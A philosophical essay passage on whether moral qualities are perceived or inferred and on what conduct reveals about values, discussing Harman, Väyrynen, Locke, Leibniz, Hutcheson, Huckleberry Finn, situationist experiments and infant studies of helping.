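This counts against the idea that everyone is born with a fixed rule about intentions, but Dwyer never claimed that. She expects local conditions to shape a child's moral grammar, as they shape her language. Prinz compares this kind of moral grammar to the blue-headed wrasse, a fish that can be male or female depending on its circumstances but has only those two settings. If morality worked like that, he argues, we should find a fixed number of variants. Barrett's results look more like differences of degree, which are easier to explain by learning.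 However, a society's average could be intermediate because some members ignore intentions and others don't.

People everywhere give intentions *some* weight, but this is weaker evidence for nativism than it might seem. Anyone who lives with other people has a practical reason to care whether a blow was deliberate, because someone who hits on purpose is more likely to do it again.

Studying younger children on Yasawa Island would be more informative than studying adults in more societies. If three-year-olds there excuse accidents as readily as American children do and become stricter as they grow up, learning would explain their later strictness, but their initial tendency to excuse accidents would come from something earlier. If they are strict from the start, American children have probably learned to excuse accidents.

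## Whether moral qualities are perceived or inferred

In 1977 the philosopher Gilbert Harman asked readers to imagine rounding a corner and seeing young hoodlums pour petrol on a cat and set it alight. He wrote that you wouldn't have to work anything out, because "you can see that it is wrong". Most people would react at once, but philosophers disagree about what kind of reaction this is.

On one reading, when you see people burning a cat, you perceive the wrongness in the experience itself, without inferring it. Philosophers call this moral perception. On the other reading, you see only people burning a cat, and you infer that it is wrong because you already believe that cruelty to animals is wrong. You may make this inference too fast to notice.

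Harman preferred the second reading. As Pomona College's *Reply to Harman* (2022) explains, he thought your existing belief about cruelty best explains why you think "that's wrong!" He held that every observation, moral or not, depends on what he called theories, so even seeing that a cat is in pain takes some understanding of animals and pain.

If people perceive wrongness directly, they could tell cruel acts from kind ones without any principle, even a tacit one. Hutcheson's moral sense and McDowell's trained perception would both work this way. If people infer wrongness from a general belief about cruelty, they need that belief before they can judge a cruel act wrong.

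### What seeing a wrong would involve

People say they "see" that an act is wrong, but they also say they "see" that an argument fails, so the word doesn't settle whether they perceive wrongness. Väyrynen (2017), in *Doubts about Moral Perception*, distinguishes a whole experience from the perception that forms part of it. If someone hears strange noises in a dark forest and feels frightened, the fear is part of her experience, but she doesn't hear it. Similarly, if you watch someone burn a cat, your experience might include a sense of wrongness that isn't part of what you see.

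Audi (2015), in *Moral Perception Defended*, accepts that wrongness, unlike red, has no sensory appearance of its own. But he thinks you can see one person wrong another by seeing him slash the tyres of her car, and that moral emotions can combine with what you see. Preston Werner makes the bolder claim that an experience can represent an act as bad, and is then accurate only if the act is bad.

Väyrynen points out that both sides can agree that people see the burning, that it normally upsets them, and that an inference can be unconscious. They can also agree that recognising wrongs by looking is a skill that takes training. They therefore disagree mostly about what happens in an adult who already has the skill.

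### Whether wrongness can affect the eye

When you see someone set a cat on fire, light from the cat and the flames reaches your eyes, but no light comes from the wrongness of the act. Harman contrasted this case with a physicist who sees a vapour trail in a cloud chamber, a device that makes the paths of particles visible, and concludes that a proton has passed. The proton helps to explain what she sees because it made the trail. According to Pomona College, Harman thought that upbringing and psychology explain moral observations, and that we would have the same moral thoughts even if there were no moral facts.

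The philosopher Nicholas Sturgeon replied that an act can't stop being wrong unless something else about it changes too. For the hoodlums' act not to be wrong, they would have to be doing something different, such as burning a stuffed toy, and then you wouldn't have thought it wrong. This is a good answer to the charge that wrongness makes no difference to what people think, but it doesn't show that people perceive wrongness, because someone who merely applied a belief about cruelty would also react differently to a toy.

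Audi's account avoids the difficulty about light, because you see the wrong by seeing someone slash the tyres, and the slashing affects the eye in the ordinary way. But a man slashing his own tyres would look the same. To see the wrong, you have to know whose car it is, and ownership isn't visible. Väyrynen notes that many of the facts that make acts wrong are social or historical, and doubts that people perceive all of them.

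The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Perception* concludes that much of this debate continues older debates about perception in general. For example, a barn looks the same from the road as a painted barn front, yet we ordinarily say that people see barns. A defender of moral perception can say that people see wrongs in the same fallible way. The comparison seems fair but limited, because part of a barn is visible from the road, while wrongness may have no visible part.

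### Norma, Alex and the physicist

Philosophers often argue about perception by comparing two experiences, such as seeing pine trees before and after you learn to recognise them. The trees look different afterwards, even though their shapes and colours haven't changed. One explanation is that your experience now represents them as pines.

In *Moral perception and the contents of experience*, Werner (2016) applies this method to morality by comparing normal observers with people whose emotional empathy is impaired. Väyrynen presents a similar comparison through two imaginary people, Norma and Alex, who both watch the hoodlums burn the cat. Norma is horrified, and the act strikes her as bad. Alex feels no revulsion, but he can tell from the cat's cries and movements that it is suffering, and he infers from this and the moral norms he knows that the act is bad.

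The two observers see the same flames, so something else must explain the difference between their experiences. Werner argues that badness is represented in the normal observer's experience and not in the other person's. He assumes that moral facts exist and that people can know some of them. Väyrynen describes one way this could happen. The sight of the burning sets off an emotion that Norma's moral beliefs helped to form, and the emotion then changes her perception, adding badness to it.

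Väyrynen replies with the case of Marie, a trained physicist who looks into a cloud chamber and immediately knows that a proton has gone by. Like Norma, she is reliable and feels sure, and she no longer has to reason her way to the conclusion as a beginner would. Yet her experience may represent only a trail of vapour, and training may have made the step from trail to proton automatic. If so, training could also explain Norma's reaction.

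Väyrynen makes a similar point about two wine experts. Greg, a winemaker, says he tastes various qualities in a wine and judges from them whether it is fine. Michael says he can taste the fineness itself. They probably have much the same training and could sort the same bottles equally well. Väyrynen thinks they differ mainly in how quickly they reach the judgement and how closely it blends with their enjoyment, so there is little reason to credit Michael with an extra kind of perception.

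Väyrynen also observes that people react in much the same way to photographs, imagined scenes and descriptions. Harman's readers, for example, have only read about the cat, yet burning it still strikes them as wrong. A general ability to judge acts, whatever the source of information, would explain all these reactions. If sight has its own moral ability, the readers' reaction needs a separate explanation.

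A defender of moral perception could answer that imagination draws on perception. People who have seen red can imagine it, and nobody concludes from this that they don't see red. This answer works better for vivid mental pictures than for a bare report that somebody burned a cat. Väyrynen's explanation is simpler, but he argues only that we should prefer it and doesn't claim to have proved that moral perception is impossible.

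### Reactions that survive a change of mind

Defenders of moral perception can also point out that some moral reactions persist after people stop believing they are correct. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, arrowheads at the ends of two equal lines make them look unequal, even after you have measured them. Similarly, a utilitarian might convince herself that burning the cat would prevent greater suffering, yet it might still seem wrong to her. If her reaction were only a conclusion from her beliefs, we might expect it to change when they did.

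Väyrynen answers that habits and emotions can be just as stubborn. He mentions a person who still feels disgust at affection between two men long after deciding there is nothing wrong with it. Both theories can explain this as an emotion that hasn't yet changed to match the belief. Some reactions do change. For example, many people who give up meat on moral grounds come to see meals differently.

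He also considers what people do when they doubt such a reaction. They check whether two lines are equal by measuring them or looking more closely, but they usually check whether an act is really wrong by imagining it from someone else's point of view or looking for a relevant fact they have missed. The moral check looks more like checking a judgement than checking eyesight. The difference isn't entirely sharp, though, since the mother-in-law in Murdoch's example corrected her opinion partly by looking at her daughter-in-law again.

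Moral perception might also justify moral beliefs less than its defenders hope. If Norma's beliefs help to form what she perceives, mistakes in those beliefs carry over into her perception. Like the slave owner's son, she would then be unable to use what she sees to check the beliefs that helped to form it.

### Noticing what matters

Werner later defended a different kind of moral perception with Jonna Vance in *Attentional Moral Perception* (2022). They argue that part of being virtuous is having perception attuned to the morally relevant features of a scene. At a noisy party, for example, a considerate guest's eyes might go to the one person standing alone. The guest needn't see any wrongness or goodness, only the facts on which they depend.

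This kind of moral perception is easier to believe in, and it fits McDowell's description of a kind person to whom a friend's trouble stands out. However, *Seeing Wrongness* (2024) objects that perceptual attention isn't the only process involved in the experiments Vance and Werner cite, and that thought processes explain most of the results. The guest may notice the lonely person because she was already thinking about who might need company.

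Attention also can't be the whole of moral discrimination. A bully is also quick to spot the person standing alone, and may watch her more closely than the considerate guest does. Hutton (2023), in *What Attentional Moral Perception Cannot Do but Emotions Can*, looks to emotion for what is missing. That seems right about the bully, who notices what the guest notices but lacks the guest's feelings.

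### Words that appear for a twentieth of a second

*The moral pop-out effect* (Gantman and Van Bavel, 2014) reports three experiments on whether moral content affects vision. Words and meaningless strings of letters appeared on a screen for about 40 to 60 milliseconds before another pattern covered them, so that participants could only just make them out. Participants had to say whether each string was a word. Some words were moral, such as "illegal", and others were not, such as "limited". The two sets were matched for word length and for how common the words are in English.

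Gantman and Van Bavel found that participants correctly identified moral words more often than other words, and concluded that moral concerns may shape what reaches awareness. Bownds (2014), in *Morality and perception speed*, summarises the finding as a difference in time, with moral words recognisable after 40 milliseconds and other words after 50.

Chaz Firestone and Brian Scholl suspected that the effect came from memory. Recognising a word involves matching what you see with a word you remember, and people do this faster after a related word, so they recognise "nurse" more easily after "doctor" than after "butter". Gantman and Van Bavel's moral words, such as "law", "justice", "crime" and "guilty", were closely related, while the other words, such as "steel" and "exchange", were mostly unrelated. Seeing one moral word could therefore have made the next easier to recognise, even if vision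 processes moral words no differently from other words.

If so, any set of related words should produce the same effect. Firestone and Scholl (2015), in *Enhanced visual awareness for morality and pajamas*, repeated the test with words about clothing, such as "robe" and "slippers". Each word or non-word appeared for 50 milliseconds, and a row of ampersands then covered it for 200 milliseconds. People identified the clothing words more accurately than unrelated words, and the same was true of words about transport.

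In reply, Gantman and Van Bavel complained that Firestone and Scholl hadn't assigned people at random to the moral, clothing and transport experiments, which makes it hard to compare the results. Firestone and Scholl had also reported averages showing that the clothing and transport words made one another easier to recognise, but not those for the moral words. And although "kill" and "just" both concern morality, they may be less closely connected in memory than "pilot" and "airport".

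These complaints are reasonable, and they leave open whether relatedness explains all of the moral effect. But Firestone and Scholl didn't need to show that the effects were equally large. Words like "slippers" produce an effect too, so better recognition of moral words is no longer good evidence that vision treats morality specially. Gantman and Van Bavel don't claim that it does, since they expect the same effect for anything people have a strong motive to notice, such as food words when people are hungry.

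*Individual differences in the early recognition of moral information in lexical processing* describes an experiment that measured electrical activity in the brain. One early response to written words was stronger for moral words than for neutral ones, but only in people who placed more weight on harm and care. The researchers who first described this response linked it to each person's learning. Perhaps people who care more about harm have read and thought more about it.

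All these experiments used words such as "illegal" rather than examples of wrong acts. Someone could recognise such a word quickly but be slow to notice that one colleague is bullying another. The experiments also can't show that any moral ability is innate, because every participant had learned to read.

### Moving shapes

Films of moving shapes come closer to Harman's case, because people watch something happen. In the 1940s the psychologist Albert Michotte showed people a black square that moved towards a red one and stopped on reaching it. The red square immediately moved off at the same speed. *Michotte's research on perceptual impressions of causality* reports that people saw the black square *make* the red one move. According to *A comparative study of causal perception in Guinea baboons*, this impression disappears if there is a pause between the two movements or a gap between the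 squares.

A moral judgement often depends on who caused the harm, so changing what people see as the cause could change whom they blame. De Freitas and Alvarez argued in 2018 that visual cues to causation do shift moral judgements. If so, moral judgement depends partly on vision, but this wouldn't show that people see wrongness, because they might see who caused the harm and then judge that person.

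Sosa, Ullman and colleagues (2021), in *Moral dynamics*, count De Freitas and Alvarez among several researchers who connect visual features directly with moral judgements. On such accounts, observers might condemn someone more for travelling further to push a victim into danger just because the distance is greater. Sosa and colleagues think observers use the distance to infer what the person wanted.

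Their films showed a blue figure, a green figure and a red fireball. The blue figure could see the fireball and was immune to it, but the green figure couldn't see it and got burned on contact. Observers watched the blue figure push the green one into the fireball and had to decide how bad that was.

Sosa and colleagues assume that people expect others to weigh rewards against costs:

utility = reward − cost

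In these films, the cost is physical effort. If the blue figure makes a great effort to harm the green one, it presumably expected a large reward from the harm, and so wanted it badly. The model therefore makes blame proportional to the total effort a figure puts into causing harm. A figure that crosses the whole screen to shove its victim into the fire gets more blame than one that nudges its victim in passing.

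In the model, only effort aimed at the harm counts. If the blue figure first runs around in circles, that effort is left out, so an observer must already have some idea of what the figure is trying to do. This is similar to Mikhail's account, in which people work out what Frank intends before they condemn him. Sosa and colleagues tested the model's predictions in three experiments and found that they matched people's judgements well.

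Effort is a limited guide to malice outside such films, since poisoning someone may take less effort than punching him. Sosa and colleagues acknowledge that real actions also involve things like risk and mental effort, and that moral evaluation depends on more than their model includes. Still, their explanation is more plausible than a direct link from distance to blame, because a long run towards someone could equally be an attempt to rescue him.

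In their model, the inference can also be fast and automatic, so a quick moral reaction to a film does not prove that the observer perceived the moral quality rather than inferred it.

### What a fast reaction shows about its origin

A quick, effortless reaction need not be inborn, since Marie became quick through training. McHugh, McGann and colleagues (2021), in *Moral Judgment as Categorization (MJAC)*, propose that people learn to classify acts as right or wrong in a similar way, and that with repetition the classifications become habits. A person who had learned this way could react to the burning cat just as fast as someone born with a moral sense.

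Slowness is equally poor evidence of learning, because a person could have an inborn reaction to betrayal and still need several minutes to realise that a friend has betrayed him.

A fast reaction, like the alarm of Mencius's onlooker at the well, suggests that someone isn't consulting an explicit principle at that moment, but principles may have played a part earlier. Someone might learn as a child that hurting animals is wrong, apply the rule deliberately for a while, and eventually react without thinking of it. The girl at the nursery is evidence that discrimination comes before explicit principle because she can't state a principle, not because she shouts quickly.

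Väyrynen briefly mentions the possibility that moral qualities are built into our perceptual system from birth, but doesn't find it promising. Some abilities that moral judgement relies on may still be present very early. *A comparative study of causal perception in Guinea baboons* cites evidence that newborns pay more attention when one object directly sets another moving. Even if the ability to see causes is innate, it isn't specific to morality, because people use it just as much when they watch billiards.

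Comparing Norma with Alex is more useful for deciding whether moral discrimination is innate than measuring how quickly anyone reacts. If Alex has been unable to share others' distress since birth, and no upbringing would have given him Norma's horror, then her horror depends on something she didn't learn. But that might only be a capacity to feel distress at another creature's pain, which Prinz and J. S. Mill already accept is unlearned. To support moral nativism, researchers would have to find people who feel that distress normally but cannot learn to tell a cruel injury from an accidental one, despite understanding causes and intentions in other matters.

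## Whether conduct shows what a person values

Norma and Alex agree that burning the cat is cruel, although only Norma is horrified. Their agreement doesn't show how much either of them cares about cats. To find that out, we would want to know what they do next, such as whether they try to stop the hoodlums or walk on. In their argument over innate moral rules, Locke and Leibniz had to decide what a person's actions reveal about the rules in his mind, and they disagreed about how far to trust such evidence.

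### Locke's argument from conduct

Locke wrote in *No Innate Practical Principles* that he had "always thought the actions of men the best interpreters of their thoughts". He was answering an objection he expected from his opponents, that people who break a moral rule still accept it inwardly. He added that a practical principle is supposed to guide action, so it would be strange for nature to give people one that they only contemplate. He argued that an innate rule of justice should affect everyone's conduct at all times, as the desire for happiness does.

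Locke trusted what people say less than what they do. Each of us gains when others are honest, so we have a motive to praise honesty whether or not we mean to practise it. He remarked that the golden rule is "more commended than practised", though people would think it mad to teach that it isn't a rule.

His argument from conduct has three premises:

1. If a moral rule were innate, everyone would know for certain that it was binding and that God would punish them for breaking it.
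2. People who knew this could not break the rule calmly, and bystanders who knew it would not let the breach pass without blame.
3. For each supposed innate rule, there is some society whose members break it calmly and without blame.

It follows that none of these rules is innate. Locke supported the third premise with many cases, including the Greeks and Romans who left infants to die. He wrote that the Mingrelians, who were Christians, buried children alive without scruple, and that people in part of Asia carried the hopelessly sick outdoors and left them there. He also wrote that where fashion had made duelling honourable, men killed each other without remorse, and a man who refused to fight might be disgraced. Duelling is one of his better examples, because his readers could check it without relying on travellers' tales.

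Locke conceded that breaking a rule does not prove that someone doesn't know it. If a thief is ashamed, or afraid of what people will say, the rule still has some influence on him. People may also profess rules they don't believe in, to keep their reputation. Locke therefore drew his conclusion only from breaches that a whole society allows in public.

The concession makes his argument better than his remark about actions and thoughts suggests. He considers how the person feels about the act and how bystanders respond, as well as the act itself. Some of his examples fail this stricter test. He describes an army sacking a town, where robbery and murder become "the sports of men set at liberty from punishment and censure". But the same soldiers would probably condemn looting in their own town, and some may have felt ashamed once they were sober and out of danger. The exposure of infants is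 a stronger case, because it went on for generations in peacetime.

Even that case supports less than Locke wanted. It is good evidence that Greek and Roman parents did not believe they were breaking a law that God would certainly enforce. It doesn't show that they cared nothing for their children. Locke wrote that they exposed infants "without pity or remorse", but a public custom shows whether people are willing to condemn an act, and a father could follow the custom and grieve in private.

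### Leibniz on passion, prejudice and custom

Leibniz accepted that people do terrible things without remorse, but he denied that this shows they have no moral instincts. He thought instincts of conscience incline people to act without forcing them to. In his view, our passions lead us to resist these instincts, our prejudices obscure them, and "contrary customs distort them".

Leibniz's example of passion is people who eat and drink what they know will make them ill or kill them. They turn their thoughts away from the consequences, because the present affects them more strongly than the future. He added that even sincere believers neglect heaven and hell in this way. This is a good answer to Locke's second premise, since people can enjoy drinking even when they expect a hangover.

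Leibniz's appeal to passion is a weaker answer to Locke's best cases. A drinker doesn't usually claim that hangovers are imaginary, and no society teaches its children that they are. Passion can explain why one person breaks a rule he accepts, but not why a whole people approves of the breach when nobody is tempted. Leibniz has to explain that by prejudice and custom. He said that if the ancients allowed parents to expose infants, this shows only that they misread what nature had engraved in their souls. He also argued that people would dispute and disobey geometry, in spite of Euclid's proofs, if it conflicted with their passions and interests as much as morality does.

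If passion, prejudice and custom can explain away any cruel act, it is hard to see what conduct could count against his view. He did make one claim that conduct could in principle disprove. He thought that although most wicked customs are permitted somewhere, the great majority of people condemn them most of the time, and that natural feeling pushes custom in the right direction. Locke would have attributed this tendency to people everywhere approving of rules that hold their society together. The tendency seems real, but both explanations predict it, so it can't show which one is right.

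Leibniz also believed that perceptions too slight for us to notice often determine what we do. Roinila describes the resulting scale of inclinations, which runs from those too faint to notice, through those we feel but can't explain, to those that come from reason and that we understand. Hunger, for example, begins as slight discomforts that we notice only as they grow. If concern for another person can work like this, someone's conduct may reveal a value that they don't know they have and would deny if asked.

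### Hutcheson on judging other people

Hutcheson wrote that, in deciding how highly people rate virtue, "We must not form our Judgment in this matter from the Actions of Men". He argued that self-interest often overpowers moral feeling, and that people who see only some of the consequences do harm while believing they are doing good. He proposed looking instead at how people judge others when they have no stake in the matter, because then "human Nature is calm and undisturb'd, and shews its true Face".

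Hutcheson used the story of Regulus, a Roman general whom the Carthaginians captured and sent home on parole to negotiate. Regulus advised Rome to refuse their terms, then kept his promise to return, and the Carthaginians tortured him to death. Hutcheson observed that every reader wishes Regulus a better fate, but wants the Carthaginians to relent rather than Regulus to break his word. He thought daydreams show the same thing. People who imagine becoming rich and happy don't picture getting there by treachery, and at worst they hope for a lucky accident.

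Hutcheson argued that Roman crowds at gladiator fights admired courage, pitied the wounded and blamed the more aggressive fighter for his cruelty. He was answering an apparent counterexample, that the crowds paid attention to little except bloodshed. He thought they failed to notice that they had caused the suffering themselves by coming. He also predicted that a candidate for office who offered voters nothing but misery, by emptying the hospitals into the arena or butchering slaves who were tied up, would have lost to a rival whose shows included some virtue.

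This prediction is a good test because it separates a taste for courage from a taste for suffering. But Roman audiences did watch executioners kill unarmed prisoners, sometimes at the same day's show as the gladiators. Hutcheson could reply that the crowd believed the prisoners deserved it.

A bigger difficulty is that people can judge others without giving anything up. Locke would have suspected that readers praise Regulus from the habit of praising promise-keepers, who are useful to everyone. Regulus has been dead for more than 2,000 years and can't be useful to anyone now, which weakens that suspicion. Still, a woman might sincerely admire him and break every promise that became inconvenient. Her admiration would show that she can tell good faith from treachery and likes to see good faith in others, but not what she would give up to keep her own promises.

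Locke and Hutcheson each looked for people free of a distorting influence, which was punishment and blame for Locke and personal gain for Hutcheson. A soldier looting a captured town meets Locke's condition but has a great deal to gain. Someone reading about the looting a century later meets Hutcheson's, but she also has nothing to lose. It would be more informative to watch someone do something that he believes will leave him much worse off and bring him no reward.

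### Huckleberry Finn

Philosophers have found such a person in Mark Twain's novel *Adventures of Huckleberry Finn*. Huck is a white boy from Missouri, travelling down the Mississippi on a raft with Jim, who has escaped from slavery. As they approach the free states, Huck's conscience torments him for helping to rob Jim's owner, Miss Watson, who never did him any harm. He sets off in a canoe to report Jim. Two armed men looking for runaways ask him whether the man on the raft is white or black, and he finds he can't give Jim up. He says the man is white and tricks them into thinking there is smallpox on board.

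Afterwards Huck feels that he has done wrong. But he thinks he would feel just as bad if he had handed Jim over, so he decides that from then on he will do "whichever come handiest at the time". Later he writes to Miss Watson to tell her where Jim is, then tears up the letter, expecting to go to hell for it.

Bennett (1974), in *The Conscience of Huckleberry Finn*, treats Huck's decision not to turn Jim in as a contest between sympathy and a bad morality. By "sympathy" he means every sort of fellow-feeling, and by a "bad morality" he means one whose principles Bennett deeply disapproves of. Nobody taught Huck any principles when he was very young. The only ones he has met since are those of rural Missouri, where owning a slave is just one kind of ownership, and he has never thought to question them. Turning Jim in therefore seems to him clearly right, but he doesn't do it because he feels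 for Jim.

On this reading, all of Huck's reasons support his conscience, and he has only a feeling to set against them. *Mr Bennett on Huckleberry Finn* (1975) notes that a victory for sympathy, though it may be a good thing, is therefore also a victory of irrationality over reason. Bennett did not recommend always following sympathy, and pointed out that it can conflict with good moralities too, as when a parent has to hold a screaming child still for an injection.

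Bennett compared Huck with Heinrich Himmler, who helped organise the murder of Europe's Jews. Himmler told his officers that the killing was hard for decent men and that they had to go through with it. If he meant this, he felt some sympathy but acted on his bad morality, whereas Huck acted on his sympathy. Someone who saw only what the two of them did would know which motive each acted on, but not that either had felt a conflict.

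James Montmarquet denies that Huck Finn deserves praise for helping Jim, because Huck doesn't believe that he ought to help and so can't be acting on that belief. *Huck Finn, Moral Reasons and Sympathy* (2012) rejects this objection and treats Huck's response as typical of much of everyday moral life. That seems right, since few people who catch a stumbling stranger first form the belief that they ought to.

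### What Huck responds to

Nomy Arpaly, in *Unprincipled Virtue* (2003), gives Huck more credit than Bennett does. "Every sort of fellow-feeling" covers a wide range of motives. If Huck protected Jim only because he was too squeamish to watch an arrest, he would have done the right thing by luck. But Huck has spent a long time on the raft listening to Jim's hopes and fears, including his plan to buy his wife and children out of slavery. Arpaly thinks Huck has come to see, without ever reasoning about it, that Jim is a person like himself. On her view, Huck can't hand Jim over because Jim is a person, which is also what makes handing him over wrong.

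According to Arpaly, Huck acts for the right reason without knowing that it is the right reason. He values Jim as a person, though the principles he would state deny that Jim is one. He is mistaken about what morality requires, but that doesn't determine what he cares about.

This also answers the charge of irrationality. People can respond to a good reason without being able to state it, as the girl at the nursery responds to the fact that Anna is hurt. Leibniz's unnoticed perceptions would work similarly. McDowell's kind person is less like Huck, because Huck thinks he is doing the wrong thing.

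Arpaly's account of Huck's motive is harder to establish, because several motives would lead him to tell the same lie about smallpox. In other situations, those motives would lead him to act differently. If he were merely squeamish, he might let somebody else hand Jim over out of his sight. If he were acting from friendship alone, he might report a runaway he had never met. If he had come to see black people in general as persons, he should hesitate to report a stranger too.

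Twain's evidence on this is mixed. After playing a cruel trick on Jim, Huck makes himself apologise, although he has always been taught that a white boy shouldn't apologise to a black man. That looks like respect and not just pity. But later he tells a white woman about a steamboat accident he has made up, and when she asks if anyone was hurt, he says no, then adds that a black man was killed. He is pretending to be another boy and may be saying what she expects to hear. If he isn't, he doesn't seem to apply what he has learned about Jim to other black people.

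Huck is an awkward case for Hutcheson's method. When Tom Sawyer, a respectable boy, offers to help free Jim, Huck thinks less of him for it. Huck badly needs the help, so he gains nothing from this opinion. By Hutcheson's standard, the opinion should show his true moral feelings, but it reflects what he learned in Missouri. His conduct is a better guide to those feelings. Hutcheson could reply that custom has given Huck a false idea of whom slavery harms, but that would mean disinterested judgements need correcting as much as actions do.

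Locke's view that conscience is an opinion people may pick up from those around them fits Huck well. Huck broke the rule but felt guilty, so Locke would also have been right not to conclude that he had rejected it. But if "thoughts" means Huck's opinions about right and wrong, his actions are poor evidence of his thoughts and much better evidence of his values.

Some readers doubt that Huck simply believes he is doing wrong. Twain described the book as one in which "a sound heart & a deformed conscience come into collision". Huck has also promised not to tell on Jim, and Jim praises him for keeping the promise just as he paddles away to break it. If Huck feels bound by that promise, he has a moral reason on each side, and his case is less unusual than Bennett and Arpaly suppose. Arpaly has replied that her argument doesn't depend on whether they read Twain correctly. She is right that a boy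 like the one they describe could exist, which is enough to show that a person's values can differ from his principles. In real life, though, no narrator would tell us what the boy was thinking, and we would have to infer his values from the lie about smallpox alone.

### Whether character is stable enough to infer

Huck protects Jim more than once and under different pressures, which makes it more likely that he values Jim and didn't just lose his nerve. Inferring values from conduct relies on this kind of consistency. Some psychologists and philosophers think conduct is much less consistent than people suppose.

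The classic evidence comes from *Studies in Deceit* (1928), for which Hugh Hartshorne and Mark May gave more than 10,000 American schoolchildren seemingly safe chances to cheat, lie or steal. In one test, pupils marked their own papers from an answer key, not knowing that the researchers had already copied their answers. In others, they could peek during a party game, exaggerate their results in an athletic contest or keep coins that came with a puzzle.

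Hartshorne and May found that children who cheated in one kind of test were only somewhat more likely to cheat in another. The average correlation between different kinds of test was about 0.23. If half the children cheated on each of two tests, that correlation would mean that about 62% of those who cheated on the first also cheated on the second, compared with about 38% of those who had been honest on the first. Children were much more consistent when the situations were nearly the same. When they had two chances to copy from an answer key, for example, the correlation was about 0.7. Hartshorne and May concluded that children learn to be honest in particular kinds of situation and do not acquire honesty in general.

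Gilbert Harman, the philosopher who described the burning cat, argued in 1999 that there may be no such things as character traits in the ordinary sense. He thought people who explain an act by the agent's character usually overlook the situation. John Doris defended a more moderate view in *Lack of Character* (2002). He accepted that people have lasting dispositions, but thought most of them are narrow. For example, a child might reliably resist copying from an answer key but regularly cheat at games.

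Both relied on experiments in which small changes to a situation had large effects. In 1973 John Darley and Daniel Batson sent 40 students from a theological seminary to another building to give a talk. On the way, each passed a man slumped in a doorway. Of those with time to spare, 63% offered some help, compared with 45% of those in a moderate hurry and 10% of those who were already late. Whether the talk was about the Good Samaritan made no significant difference. In another experiment that Doris used, Alice Isen and Paula Levin left a dime in some public telephones, and a woman then dropped her papers near each caller. Fourteen of the 16 people who had found a dime helped her, compared with one of the 25 who hadn't. Some later attempts to repeat this experiment found no effect, so it deserves less weight than the others.

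Defenders of character have several replies. One is statistical. A single test is a crude measure, just as a single question is a poor examination, and adding tests together removes some of the noise. A standard formula predicts how well a total over *k* tests will correlate with a total over another *k* tests of the same kind, when the average correlation between single tests is *r*:

correlation between totals = *kr* ÷ (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)

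Hartshorne and May's nine tests of honesty had an average correlation of 0.23, so a child's total score on them should correlate about 0.73 with her total on nine similar tests. This suggests that some children are more honest overall than others, and that a long enough record would identify them. It doesn't refute Doris, because the same total would correlate only about 0.41 with the child's behaviour on a tenth test, which makes even a long record a rather poor guide to what someone will do on a particular occasion.

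Gopal Sreenivasan objected in 2002 that the experimenters had decided for themselves which situations called for honesty. A child who pockets loose change may believe in "finders keepers" and not think she is stealing. If so, she can look inconsistent to the experimenters while being consistent by her own standards. This is a serious problem for inferring values from conduct, because the observer has to know how the person saw the situation.

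Aristotle's followers also reply that they never thought virtue was common, least of all in children still in training. This reply lets them keep the ideal of a virtuous person, but they concede a good deal to Harman about everybody else.

A person's behaviour can also vary between situations while their values stay the same. Suppose a girl cares somewhat about honesty and a great deal about not disappointing her father, who minds about her marks. She will cheat in arithmetic and play fair at parties. The late seminarians may have faced a similar conflict, since somebody was waiting for them. Darley and Batson themselves suggested that conflict explained the failure to stop better than callousness did. Yuichi Shoda, Walter Mischel and Jack Wright found patterns of this kind among children at a summer camp in 1994. One child might regularly become aggressive when other children teased him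 but not when an adult scolded him, and another might do the reverse. Their average levels of aggression would not show this difference.

This reply preserves the idea that people have stable values, but it makes those values harder to observe. The same dishonest act could come from weak concern for honesty or from strong concern that met a stronger temptation, and an observer needs to know what was at stake for the person to tell which. In Locke's example of an army sacking a town, the soldiers' crimes show what those men would do when their officers allowed it and everybody around them was doing it, but we could not predict from those crimes how they treated their neighbours.

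### What each position implies for an observer

An observer who wants to know someone's values can consider that person's conduct, remorse, judgements of other people, verdicts on paired cases such as Ned's and Oscar's, and upbringing. The four positions on where moral discrimination comes from would lead her to rely on different kinds of evidence. Locke, Hutcheson and McDowell stated some of these consequences themselves. Entries marked "inferred" seem to follow from a position, but its holders did not state them.

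The moral grammar account differs most from the others on this question. A speaker who makes a grammatical slip when tired still knows the grammar of her language, and a person who attacks somebody in a rage might still judge the attack by the same tacit rules as everyone else. A person's verdicts on paired cases would show which distinctions she draws but not whether she cares about them, so on this view an observer could know her whole moral grammar and still not know her values.

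On Aristotle's view, what a person enjoys is also evidence of what she values. Upbringing matters for Aristotle because it explains how she sees a situation, and for Locke because it explains which opinions her conscience enforces.

| Position | Evidence to weigh most | What a wrong act shows | Whether an outsider can extend the pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned | Conduct, together with remorse and public blame (Locke); upbringing, to explain the remorse (inferred) | Little if the person is ashamed; if society openly allows the act, that no innate rule forbids it (Locke) | Yes, by finding out what those around the person praised and punished (inferred) |
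| Moral sense | Judgements of other people when the judge has no stake (Hutcheson) | Often only that self-interest won, or that the person misjudged the consequences (Hutcheson) | Roughly, by working out which acts look kind to the person, given her other beliefs (inferred) |
| Moral grammar | Verdicts on paired cases that differ in one respect (inferred from the experimenters' methods) | Almost nothing about her tacit rules (inferred) | Yes for her verdicts, once someone has found the rules; not for her conduct (inferred) |
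| Training | Upbringing, and conduct over a long period, including what she enjoys (inferred from Aristotle) | That her training is incomplete, or that she failed to see what mattered (inferred) | Only by coming to see situations as she does (McDowell) |

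## What an observer must assume to infer values from behaviour

If a one-year-old works out what people value, she has to do it from what she sees them do, because she can't ask about their upbringing or their conscience. Two research groups published experiments in 2026 on whether infants make such inferences, and they came to different conclusions.

### What infants expect of a helper

Someone who helps another person up a hill may be kind to everyone, or may just be fond of that person. In *Infants use helping to infer the existence and strength of caring relationships*, Pepe, Woo and colleagues (2026) investigated which explanation infants assume. They ran four experiments over video calls, each with 52 infants aged 14 or 15 months. The infants watched animated films, and the researchers treated longer looking as a sign of surprise.

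In the first experiment, a yellow ball struggled to push a boulder uphill. One character helped it, and another shoved the ball and the boulder back down. In a new scene, a wall blocked the ball's path, and either the helper or the hinderer moved the wall aside. Infants looked longer on average when the hinderer did this (20.9 seconds) than when the helper did (17.2 seconds), so they seemed to expect the helper to go on helping. In the second experiment, the wall blocked a purple cone that the infants hadn't seen before, and they looked for about as long when the hinderer moved the wall (19.4 seconds) as when the helper did (19.6 seconds).

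A kind character should help strangers too. Pepe and colleagues therefore concluded that infants had inferred a relationship between the helper and the ball, not a kind disposition.

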